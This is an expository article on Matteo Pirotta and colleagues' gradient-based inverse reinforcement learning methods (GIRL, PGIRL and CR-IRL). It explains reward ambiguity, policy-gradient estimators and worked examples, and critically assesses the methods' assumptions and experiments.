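# Matteo Pirotta's gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning

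## Inferring rewards from behaviour before 2016

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is optimising from records of its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The observed agent is called the expert, and most IRL methods assume that it acts optimally or nearly so. Matteo Pirotta, working with Marcello Restelli in 2016 and with Alberto Maria Metelli and Restelli in 2017, developed methods that infer the reward from the fact that an optimal expert's expected return has a gradient of zero.

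Pirotta earned a doctorate in computer science at Politecnico di Milano under Luca Bascetta and Restelli and stayed there as a postdoc. Pirotta then spent almost two years at Inria in Lille before joining Facebook AI Research in Paris in October 2018. Pirotta's web page, with a CV from October 2022, and an undated member page of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, list Meta (formerly Facebook) as the employer.

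### A taxi driver as a decision process

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the route choices of Pittsburgh taxi drivers as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices. Such a process has a set of states, here more than 300,000 road segments, and a set of actions, here some 900,000 moves from one segment to the next. A transition model P(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the Pittsburgh model, each move always leads to the same segment. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step, here a negative cost that combines time, safety, stress, fuel and wear. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the route the taxi took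 to get there.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return J is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

When γ is near 0, only the next street matters, and as γ approaches 1, the rest of the trip comes to matter too. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest J for a given reward. The inverse problem is to use recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, to find an R under which the expert's policy has the highest J.

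Most methods fix a list of reward features φᵢ(s, a) in advance and learn only the weights ωᵢ in R(s, a) = Σᵢ ωᵢ φᵢ(s, a). Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which counted miles on each class of road and turns of each kind. Learning the reward then meant learning 22 weights, which determined, for example, how many extra seconds a cab driver would drive to avoid a hard left turn.

### Why the reward and not a copy

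Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use the recordings. It fits a policy directly to the expert's actions by supervised learning, usually by choosing the policy parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable, and it needs no reward. In the master's thesis *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Restelli supervised and Pirotta co-supervised, Metelli (2017) notes that cloning needs a lot of data when the expert or the environment is random, generalises poorly, and does not describe what the expert is trying to achieve.

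The main reason to recover the reward, rather than copy the expert's actions, is that the environment may change. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) point out that when the transition model changes, the best policy may change with it. If a bridge closes, a policy cloned from a driver has no recorded action to follow, but someone who knows the driver's reward function can compute a new route from the new map. Pirotta and Restelli also mention a humanoid robot watching a human. The robot may be physically unable to perform the demonstrated actions, but it could still pursue the same reward.

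Writing a reward by hand is often hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which is much easier to demonstrate well than to describe as an exact trade-off between the things a good driver cares about, which few people could specify.

I would not take transfer for granted, though, one might object, and the objection has some support.

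A reward transfers to a new environment only as well as its features do. Metelli cites experiments in which poorly chosen reward features produced an agent that did well in its training environment but badly in a new one.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that inferring a reward is an ill-posed problem even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

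In a task without an end, a constant reward of c at every step gives every policy the same return, c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A taxi trip does end, so a constant negative reward per road segment would favour routes with few segments, but a reward of zero everywhere still makes every route optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

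Reward shaping is subtler. Give each state s a potential χ(s), an arbitrary number, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the quantity

F(s, a, s′) = γχ(s′) − χ(s)

Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of these additions is γχ(s₁) − χ(s₀) + γ²χ(s₂) − γχ(s₁) + …, and everything cancels except −χ(s₀). This term depends only on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so the optimal policies stay the same. For the taxi, χ could be minus the distance to the destination, which would add a bonus for each move closer without changing the best route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the decision process, any addition of another form may make a suboptimal policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of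 transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat differences of scale and shaping between candidate rewards as ignorable because they never change the optimal policy. They add that many other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Even shaping is harmless only if the dynamics stay the same, at least for the many methods that recover a reward R(s, a) that does not depend on the next state. For such rewards, the matching form of shaping averages χ(s′) over the transition model. If the dynamics later change, that average is out of date, the terms stop cancelling, and the recovered reward can favour the wrong policy. The ambiguity can therefore cause errors in new environments, where the reward was supposed to be more useful than a copy of the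 demonstrated policy.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first systematic treatment. They characterised the feasible reward set, meaning all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert always takes action 1. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ for the matrix under another action a, and r for the list of rewards. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

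(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r is the expert's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Any constant r, including zero, satisfies it.

Among the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, Ng and Russell preferred those that penalise mistakes heavily. They maximised the difference in value between the expert's action and the second-best action, summed over all states. They also capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. This is a sensible way to choose, but nothing in the demonstrations supports it over another.

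### Solving the forward problem again and again

When the expert's policy and the transition model are both known, Ng and Russell's calculation is a single linear program. Most methods that worked from recorded trajectories needed more computation, because they repeatedly proposed a reward, solved the forward problem for it, and compared the result with the expert.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a clear example of the loop. For a policy π, let μ(π) be the list of feature expectations, the average discounted total of each reward feature. With a linear reward, the return J is the weighted sum ω · μ(π). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights ω, of length at most 1, that maximise the margin between the expert's return and that of the best policy found so far. It then solves the forward problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list, and repeats the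 search for weights. It stops when the margin falls below a chosen threshold.

At that point some policy on the list performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, whatever that reward is. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover the reward itself. That is no great loss to someone who wants a competent driver, but it leaves out most of what someone studying the driver's values wants to know.

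Ziebart and colleagues instead dealt with the ambiguity by choosing, from the many distributions over routes that match the expert's average feature counts, the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond the match. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a route is then proportional to exp(ω · f), where f lists the route's feature totals. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and routes with higher reward are exponentially more likely. Unlike the Ng and Russell condition, this allows for an expert who sometimes errs.

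They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The improvement is real but modest. It measures how well the weights predict routes in the same city, so it is little evidence of whether they match how much the drivers actually care about each feature of a route.

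The computation is still iterative. Each step adjusts the weights according to the difference between the expert's feature counts and those the current model predicts, and each prediction requires a backward and a forward pass through the whole decision process. Ziebart and colleagues sped up the calculation by restricting it to a fixed class of reasonably good routes. They could run the passes because they had the road map. For a robot with unknown dynamics, solving the forward problem can require a full round of trial-and-error learning for each candidate reward. Pirotta and Restelli considered such methods impractical wherever an optimal policy is hard to compute.

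### Measuring a gradient from recordings

Reinforcement learning already had a tool that avoids solving for the best policy. Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, written π(a|s; θ). The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the derivative of the expected return with respect to those parameters, and it shows which small changes to the policy would raise the return. The policy gradient theorem gives it as

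∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s; θ) · Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The expectation is over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. The gradient adds up the parameter changes that would make each action more likely, each weighted by the action's expected return.

Q is hard to know, but an equivalent formula uses whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every term that does not contain θ, including the entire transition model. What remains is

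∇J(θ) = E[ (Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ)) · (Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces this expectation with an average over recorded trajectories. It can also subtract a constant, called the baseline, from each trajectory's return, which can make the estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value.

A small example shows why that helps. A driver takes the motorway with probability 0.8 and the back streets otherwise, and a single parameter θ sets that probability through a logistic curve. The motorway takes 10 minutes and the back streets 15, so the rewards are −10 and −15. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.2 for a motorway trip and −0.8 for a back-street trip. The gradient estimate is the average of this derivative times the reward, so each motorway trip contributes 0.2 × (−10) = −2 and each back-street trip −0.8 × (−15)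 = 12. Ten trips split eight to two give the correct gradient, 0.8, which means that more motorway driving would raise the average reward. If chance splits them nine to one, the estimate is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the average reward of −11 as a baseline changes the contributions to 0.2 and 3.2. The eight-to-two split still gives 0.8, and the nine-to-one split now gives 0.5, which has the correct sign.

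GPOMDP, introduced by Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett in 2001, removes another source of noise. REINFORCE multiplies every reward by the terms for every action in the trajectory, including later actions that cannot have affected the reward. GPOMDP multiplies the reward at time t only by the terms for actions up to time t, which keeps the estimate's average the same and usually reduces its variance.

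Both estimators need a stochastic policy but not the transition model. They use the reward only to score recorded states and actions, so the same recordings can yield a gradient for any candidate reward.

### Earlier ways around the loop

Before 2016, several groups had tried to avoid solving the forward problem repeatedly. Pirotta and Restelli reviewed these attempts as competitors, but the requirements they list are specific.

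Relative entropy IRL, by Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), is a version of the maximum entropy method that does not need a transition model. It reweights sampled trajectories to estimate what other policies would do. These samples have to come from an exploratory policy, so the method requires running a non-expert policy in the environment as well as recording the expert.

Klein and colleagues turned the problem into classification. In their SCIRL method (2012), states are the inputs, the expert's actions are the labels, and the classifier scores each action by the weighted feature totals that would follow it. The trained weights are the reward weights. Their later method, CSI (2013), first learns a score for each action without assuming a linear reward, treats that score as Q, and works backwards to the reward that would produce it. Pirotta and Restelli note that both methods need a deterministic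 expert. Both also need heuristics or an additional data set exploring the dynamics. This makes sense because the expert's recordings contain little about where other actions would have led.

The earlier method most similar in approach to Pirotta's is Levine and Koltun's (2012), whose objective uses gradient information about the expert's behaviour. It requires knowing the dynamics, as does a related method by Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013). That may be acceptable for a car on a known map or a simulated arm, but neither method can be used in the case Pirotta and Restelli had in mind, where only the demonstrations are available.

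## The 2016 method: choosing the reward that makes the expert's gradient smallest

Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning (GIRL), which Pirotta and Restelli presented in 2016, uses only the expert's demonstrations. It keeps the expert's policy fixed and varies the reward until the policy gradient is as close to zero as possible. The pair's 2015 precursor was titled *On the Minimization of the Policy Gradient in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

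Suppose the expert's policy parameters θᴱ maximise the expected return under the expert's reward weights ωᴱ. Then no small change to the parameters can raise the return, so its slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θᴱ, ωᴱ) = 0

The zero-gradient condition rules out every reward whose expected return has a nonzero gradient at the expert's parameters θᴱ, because a slight change of behaviour would have earned the expert more of that reward. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the expert to be optimal. The gradient is also zero at a minimum or a saddle point, so Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli added a second-order test in 2017.

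### From recordings to weights

The gradient formula contains ∇ log π, so GIRL needs the expert's policy as a formula with known parameters. If there are only recordings, the method starts with behavioural cloning within a family of policies that the user picks:

θ̂ = argmax Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ)

The sum runs over every recorded step. Metelli (2017) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the expert's policy and the fitted one. GIRL therefore builds on cloning, and errors in the clone carry over into the reward.

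The policy also has to be stochastic. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding zero-mean Gaussian noise for continuous actions and using a Gibbs policy for discrete ones. A Gibbs policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, with a temperature that sets how random the choice is.

With a linear reward, the return is a weighted sum of feature expectations, J = Σᵢ ωᵢ Jᵢ, and differentiating gives

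∇J = Σᵢ ωᵢ ∇Jᵢ = Dω

Here D is the Jacobian, with one column for each of the q reward features and one row for each of the d policy parameters. Each column is an ordinary policy gradient, so REINFORCE or GPOMDP can estimate it from the expert's recordings by putting φᵢ in place of the reward. GIRL then solves

minimise ‖Dω‖ subject to ωᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ ωᵢ = 1

D depends on the demonstrations but not on the reward weights, so once it is known, testing another reward takes a matrix multiplication. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had to solve a forward reinforcement learning problem for each new reward.

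### A one-step example

Take a state that starts at 1 and an expert who adds k to it. The reward penalises both the distance of the new state from zero and the size of the action:

R = −ω₁(1 + k)² − ω₂k²

The two feature gradients are −2(1 + k) and −2k. For an expert who chooses k = −0.75, they equal −0.5 and 1.5. The weighted gradients cancel when 0.5ω₁ = 1.5ω₂, and since the weights sum to 1, ω = (0.75, 0.25). This reward gives the state three times as much weight as effort. For weights that sum to 1, the best action is k = −ω₁, so the best action under this reward is −0.75, the same as the expert's.

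If noise in the data changes the first gradient to −0.6, the weights become about (0.71, 0.29). An agent trained on them would choose k = −0.71, close to the expert's value.

### The constraint and the shape of the problem

The method requires the reward weights to sum to 1. This fixes the reward's scale and excludes the zero reward, which would otherwise be a solution whatever the expert did.

Pirotta and Restelli describe the constraint as losing no generality, which is true of fixing the sum of the weights but not of ruling out negative ones. Ruling those out assumes that whoever designs the features knows whether the expert likes or dislikes each one. Listing every feature together with its negative does not help, because equal weights on the two cancel and bring back the zero reward.

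The minimisation is easy because it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The objective is a norm of Dω. Every norm is convex and Dω is linear in the weights, so the objective is convex in the weights. The set of allowed weights is also convex, which is a line segment for two features and a triangle for three.

Pirotta and Restelli state the result for any reward model that is convex in its parameters, which is too broad. Take R = ω²φ₁ + φ₂ with φ₁ never negative, which is convex in ω. If the policy gradients for φ₁ and φ₂ are 1 and −1, the policy gradient for R is ω² − 1. Its size is 0 at ω = −1 and ω = 1 but 1 at ω = 0, so it is not convex in ω. GIRL can still run on non-linear rewards, but a solver may stop at a local minimum. All the 2016 experiments used linear rewards, for which the result holds.

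### Reading the weights off the Pareto frontier

Linear rewards also allow a faster version, PGIRL (Plane GIRL). If the expert is optimal and D is exact, the weights satisfy Dω = 0, so linear algebra can find them in the null space of D without a search. PGIRL computes the Gram matrix DᵀD, which has the same null space as D. This q-by-q matrix contains the dot products between feature gradients. PGIRL then rescales the solution so that the weights sum to 1.

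The "plane" comes from multi-objective optimisation. Each feature is a separate objective, and each policy is a point with coordinates J₁ to J_q. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the one-step example, it runs from k = −1, which is best for the state, to k = 0, which is best for effort.

A small change δ in the policy parameters moves the point by Dᵀδ. Because Dω = 0, this movement is perpendicular to ω for every δ. All small moves from an optimal expert therefore lie in a plane tangent to the frontier, and the weight vector ω is perpendicular to that plane. At k = −0.75, a slight increase in k improves the effort objective three times as fast as it worsens the state objective. An expert who stops there must value the state objective three times as much as the effort objective.

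This gives a unique answer only if the null space is a single line, which means that D has rank q − 1. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) assume this in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*. Pirotta and Restelli write that the Gram matrix must have full rank, but the null space of a full-rank matrix contains only the zero vector.

The rank of D cannot exceed the number of policy parameters, so a policy with few parameters cannot determine the weights of many features. One parameter is just enough for the two features of the example. If we add a third feature whose gradient at k = −0.75 is 0.5, the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both make the gradient zero, as does any weighted average of them.

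Pirotta and Restelli deal with part of this problem by first discarding features that are constant, never active under the expert's policy, or linearly dependent on others, and giving them a weight of zero. This is harmless for a constant feature, but when two features have identical gradients, the choice of which to discard is arbitrary, since the demonstrations would fit equally well if the discarded feature had all the weight. Where many solutions remain, they suggest an extra criterion, such as preferring rewards that use few features.

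When there are at least as many policy parameters as features, noise in the estimated gradients can instead give D full rank, and then no non-zero weights solve Dω = 0. Ramponi and colleagues give this as the reason GIRL minimises the norm of Dω instead of looking for an exact zero, and their own method goes further by modelling the noise.

### When no reward brings the gradient to zero

Even with perfect estimates, the smallest gradient may not be zero, because the expert may make mistakes or care about something the features leave out. GIRL still returns the weights that make the gradient smallest. Pirotta and Restelli interpret these as the reward that would change the expert's policy parameters least. Here, "change" means the first gradient step, whose size can differ greatly from the distance to the parameters that are optimal for that reward.

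Suppose the expert in the one-step example chooses k = 0.2, which pushes the state further from zero. The gradients of the two objectives are −2.4 and −0.4. Because both are negative, lowering k would improve both objectives, and no allowed weights can make the gradients cancel. GIRL returns the weights (0, 1), which reward only saving effort and leave a gradient of −0.4. Under this reward, the best choice is k = 0. An expert who wanted the state to be large would choose a positive k, but expressing that preference would take a negative weight, which is not allowed.

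If the state penalty is measured in different units, so that the first feature is −0.01(1 + k)², its gradient shrinks to −0.024 and GIRL switches to the weights (1, 0), a reward that depends only on the state. The remaining gradient is far smaller than before, but the best action is now k = −1, much further from what the expert did. With an optimal expert, the change of units would do no harm because GIRL would adjust the weights to compensate.

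Pirotta and Restelli warn that the result is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small enough. Otherwise, the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward can be arbitrarily different from the expert's. The threshold depends on the problem and they offer no way to set it, so a user who sees a remaining gradient of 0.024 cannot tell from that number whether to trust the weights.

An expert who acts at random creates a different problem. The driver in the earlier example takes the 10-minute motorway on 80% of trips and the 15-minute back streets otherwise. Suppose the motorway also has a toll of 5 euros, and the features are minus the minutes and minus the euros. The gradient for each feature is 0.8 × 0.2 times the difference between the routes, which gives 0.8 for time and −0.8 for money. GIRL therefore gives each feature a weight of 0.5, which makes both routes worth −7.5 and the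 driver indifferent between them.

A driver who took the motorway on 99% of trips would get the same weights, because changing the probabilities rescales both gradients by the same factor. With a policy this flexible, GIRL can explain a mixture of choices only as indifference. Under the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, the 80% would be evidence that the driver prefers the motorway, which seems the more natural reading. The problem is smaller when the parameters do not control the randomness, as in a Gaussian policy with constant variance.

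### How far errors can move the weights

For PGIRL, Pirotta and Restelli proved a bound on the error in the weights. Let ε be an upper limit on the error, in Euclidean length, of every estimated feature gradient. Plot the q estimated gradients as points and take the shape they span, which is a segment for two features and a triangle for three. Let ρ be the radius of the largest ball of dimension q − 1 that fits inside that shape. If the expert's reward is a linear combination of the features and ε is smaller than ρ, then

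‖ωᴱ − ω̂‖ ≤ √(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²)))

The bound is about 0.10 when ε/ρ is 0.1 and about 0.52 when ε/ρ is 0.5. When ε/ρ is 1, the bound reaches √2 (about 1.41), which is uninformative because it is the greatest possible distance between two allowed sets of weights.

In the one-step example with the misestimated gradient, the two points are −0.6 and 1.5. They are 2.1 apart, so ρ is 1.05, and with ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.095. The actual error is about 0.05.

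Slight errors in the gradients can therefore tilt the plane a long way if the feature gradients nearly line up, which makes ρ small. More features also make the condition harder to meet. For two gradients a distance of 2 apart, ρ is 1, but for 20 gradients that are all that distance from one another, it is only about 0.07. Using the bound also requires a value for ε. Pirotta and Restelli cite their earlier work with Luca Bascetta for limits on the sampling error with Gaussian policies, but a badly fitted policy adds further error.

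### Tests on linear-quadratic control

Most of the experiments used linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the costs are quadratic. The one-step example is a small case of this. These tasks suit GIRL well because the experimenters know the true weights and the expert is optimal for a reward the features can express.

Pirotta and Restelli first gave the algorithms the expert's exact policy. They tested tasks with 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, drew 20 random sets of expert weights for each, and generated 5 datasets. They measured the largest error in any single weight.

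On the 2-dimensional task, REINFORCE and GPOMDP without a baseline did worse with 1,000 trajectories than their baseline versions did with 10, and GIRL failed to recover the correct weights. With a baseline, the error fell as the data grew in every dimension, and the estimators performed about equally well. eNAC, which estimates the natural gradient, did about as well too. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a matrix that corrects for how the policy is parameterised. If that matrix is invertible, the natural gradient is zero exactly when the ordinary one is.

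PGIRL was much faster than GIRL. On the 5-dimensional task, the average computing times, across all five gradient estimators, were:

| Episodes | PGIRL | GIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02–0.04 s | 3.2–46 s |
| 100 | 0.17–0.18 s | 32–250 s |
| 1,000 | 1.6–1.7 s | 257–3,613 s |

Pirotta and Restelli attribute the gap to GIRL's iterative search, which they capped at 500 function evaluations, and note that its speed depends on the implementation. GIRL's times grew steeply with the number of episodes, which suggests that the program reread the data at each evaluation. With a linear reward, it could have computed D once and searched over a small matrix, so PGIRL's advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

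They then tested the method on a one-dimensional task without giving it the expert's policy, which they estimated from trajectories using three models. The models were a linear function of the state, which is the correct form for this task, a cubic polynomial, and a combination of five Gaussian bumps. With the linear and cubic models, the error in the weights fell steadily as the data grew. With the Gaussian model, the error still fell for REINFORCE and GPOMDP, but eNAC did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories. The method can therefore recover the reward without exactly the right policy model, but a poorly matched model can make an estimator fail even if it works well when the policy is known.

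### Mountain car

Pirotta and Restelli compared their method with SCIRL, CSI, relative entropy IRL and a plain classifier that copied the expert. They used mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took the setup from Klein and colleagues' 2013 work, but made the expert choose a random action 10% of the time.

PGIRL finds the reward weights without solving the forward problem, but getting a policy from the recovered reward requires solving it once. Here Pirotta and Restelli did so with least-squares policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted the steps the resulting policy needed to reach the goal from a random position in the valley.

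PGIRL led to shorter trips than any other method when there were very few samples, but ranked between the other methods when there were more. The reward it recovered favoured low speeds near the goal, so its trips took a few more steps than those of CSI and SCIRL, whose heuristics also gave them more samples.

The step count measures how well the car drives, but it is weak evidence that PGIRL found the expert's reward. The reward had 49 features, a 7-by-7 grid of bumps over position and velocity. The policy model used a constant and two slopes for each action, or nine parameters for the usual three actions. The Jacobian's rank could therefore be at most 9, far below the 48 needed for a unique answer, so the weight vectors that satisfied the zero-gradient equation formed a space of at least 40 dimensions. The demonstrations gave no basis for picking one of them, so the reward that PGIRL returned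 depended on the extra preference for few features.

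## The 2017 method: building the reward features from the demonstrations

GIRL, Pirotta and Restelli's 2016 method, requires the user to supply reward features, and its zero-gradient condition holds at minima and saddle points as well as maxima. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli addressed both problems in 2017 with Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CR-IRL). It builds the reward features from the demonstrations, then uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected return, to choose among them.

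CR-IRL takes the same inputs as GIRL: recorded trajectories and a formula for the expert's policy.

### Phase one: values that make the gradient zero

The first phase looks for Q(s, a), the expert's expected return after each action. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient is zero when, for every policy parameter θⱼ,

Σ d(s) π(a|s) · ∂log π(a|s)/∂θⱼ · Q(s, a) = 0

The sum is over states and actions, and d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. Geometrically, Q must be orthogonal to the derivatives of the log-policy, with each state-action pair weighted in proportion to the expert's visits.

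With k policy parameters, this gives k linear equations in the unknown values of Q. Their solutions form a null space. A singular value decomposition (a standard matrix factorisation) finds a basis for it, and the basis vectors are the value features. Every linear combination of them makes the gradient zero, which GIRL's hand-picked features could not guarantee.

### Phase two: subtracting the state value

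A value is not yet a reward. Working backwards from Q to the reward that produced it takes the transition model, so CR-IRL subtracts the state value instead:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

This difference, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the expert's average in that state. Using it as the reward is a form of reward shaping with V as the potential, so the optimal policies stay the same. Computing it requires only Q and the policy. A second decomposition then gives perpendicular reward features of unit length.

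The subtraction removes any part of Q that depends on the state alone. Metelli acknowledges in his thesis that this excludes some classes of reward from CR-IRL. Every candidate reward averages to zero over the expert's actions in each state, so a plain reward of 1 for reaching a goal is never a candidate, although a reshaped version of it can be.

### Phase three: choosing the sharpest peak

The third phase looks for a reward under which the expert's parameters are a maximum and small deviations from them reduce the expected return as much as possible. At a strict maximum with curvature in every direction, all the eigenvalues of the expected return's Hessian are negative. The expected return is linear in the reward weights, so its Hessian is H = Σᵢ ωᵢHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian for reward feature i alone. CR-IRL estimates each Hᵢ once from the demonstrations.

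Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli first formulated the choice of reward weights as a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix. It minimises the largest eigenvalue, which makes the flattest direction as steep as possible. According to Metelli, the computation is enormous even with few policy parameters. A parameter that does not affect the return also keeps one eigenvalue at zero whatever the weights, so the requirement that all eigenvalues be strictly negative can be impossible to meet. Hwang, Lee and Hwang, who extended CR-IRL to tasks made of sub-tasks in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also note that this requirement is rarely met in practice.

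Minimising the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, copes with the zeros but keeps the expensive constraint. The version that Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli used in most of their experiments drops the constraint as well. It discards every feature whose own Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs and flips the sign of features that curve upwards. No remaining Hessian has a positive eigenvalue, and adding such matrices with non-negative weights cannot create one. The problem is then to minimise ω · tr, where tr lists the traces, over weights of length 1. The solution needs no solver:

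ω = −tr/‖tr‖

Each surviving feature gets a weight in proportion to its own curvature. This trace heuristic takes little computation, but it can miss good rewards. Suppose two features have diagonal Hessians with entries (−3, 1) and (1, −3). Both are saddle points, so the heuristic discards them, even though their sum has entries (−2, −2) and is a maximum.

### A three-action example

In a simple example, an expert makes a single choice among three actions with scores −1, 0 and 1. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θ · score), and the expert's θ is 0, so each action has a probability of one third. At θ = 0, the derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to θ is its score.

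Phase one therefore requires (−Q₁ + Q₃)/3 = 0, so the two outer actions must have the same value. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) span the solutions. Phase two subtracts the average, which turns the first vector into zero and leaves the second unchanged. Scaled to unit length, the remaining reward is ±(−1, 2, −1)/√6.

Phase three chooses the reward's sign by computing the second derivative of the expected return at θ = 0, which is the average of (score² − 2/3) times the reward. With the plus sign, this derivative is −2/(3√6), or about −0.27, so the expert is at a maximum and CR-IRL keeps the plus sign. With the minus sign, θ = 0 would be the worst policy in the family. The gradient is zero with either sign, so GIRL's criterion could not determine which one to use.

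Under the chosen reward, the expert earns 0 on average, and any other value of θ gives a lower average. Always taking the middle action would earn 2/√6, about 0.82, but no value of θ produces that policy, because the middle action's probability never exceeds one third. The expert is therefore the best only within its policy class. An agent with a more flexible policy, trained on this reward, would take the middle action every time.

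The expert takes all three actions equally often, so its behaviour does not favour the middle one. If the middle action had a score of 1 and the third a score of 0, the same behaviour would yield a reward that favours the third.

### Policy rank

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli measure how far a policy narrows the possible rewards by its policy rank. This is the number of independent directions among the derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to the parameters. With |S| states and |A| actions, they proved that

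rank ≤ min(k, |S||A| − |S|)

The k derivatives span at most k dimensions. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, which removes one dimension per state. In the three-action example, the bound is min(1, 3 − 1) = 1, and the rank is 1.

If the expert visits every state-action pair, the value features span |S||A| − rank dimensions, always at least |S|. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli conclude that a richer policy model narrows the set of possible rewards but cannot reduce it to one. They also warn that a rich model may overfit, because the reward must then explain the value of every parameter.

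At the rich end, however, there is nothing left to overfit. Take a softmax (or Gibbs) policy and give it a separate parameter for every action in every state. The gradient with respect to the parameter for action b in state s works out as

d(s) π(b|s) [Q(s, b) − V(s)]

If the expert visits every state and gives every action a positive probability, this is zero only when Q(s, b) = V(s) for every action b. The remaining |S| dimensions are then exactly the functions that depend only on the state, and phase two reduces them all to zero, so CR-IRL has no reward left to choose. Knowing the transition model would not help, because the reward recovered from such a Q is only a shaped version of the zero reward.

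The result matches the example of the driver who splits trips between the motorway and the back streets, whom GIRL could explain only as indifferent. CR-IRL therefore learns from an expert who mixes actions only because the policy class is restricted. It assumes that the expert would have done better if the class had allowed it. This assumption is reasonable for a machine whose controller can respond only in proportion to the state, but it is much harder to defend when an analyst picked the policy model for convenience.

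### Three experiments on learning speed

Each experiment trained a new agent on the recovered reward and measured how quickly the agent learned. In the Taxi task, a driver on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four locations and delivers the passenger to another. The true reward is −1 per step, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The expert followed a near-optimal softmax policy and took a random action with probability 0 or 0.1. CR-IRL received 100 trajectories.

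The policy model had 240 parameters, but Metelli found a rank of 195 without noise and 185 with it. The task has 500 states and six actions, and even if the demonstrations had visited every state-action pair, the reward features would have spanned about 2,300 dimensions. That left a large space of rewards to choose from using the Hessian.

At both noise levels, an agent trained with REINFORCE learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true reward. Maximum entropy IRL, given the same reward features, led to much slower learning. A linear-programming method that outputs a policy directly was very sensitive to noise. When Metelli supplied 100 features from a different automatic procedure, the linear-programming method instead beat the trace heuristic at both noise levels. The Hessian step seems to work well mainly on the features from CR-IRL's first two phases.

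CR-IRL also beat behavioural cloning. A reviewer of the paper by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli objected that CR-IRL used the expert's exact policy model while the clone used a different one. The published version includes clones with noise levels of 0 and 0.1, and still reports that cloning is very vulnerable to noise. The comparison also favours CR-IRL because a faithful clone of an expert who acts at random 10% of the time will do the same, whereas the agent trained on the recovered reward used a policy without that noise.

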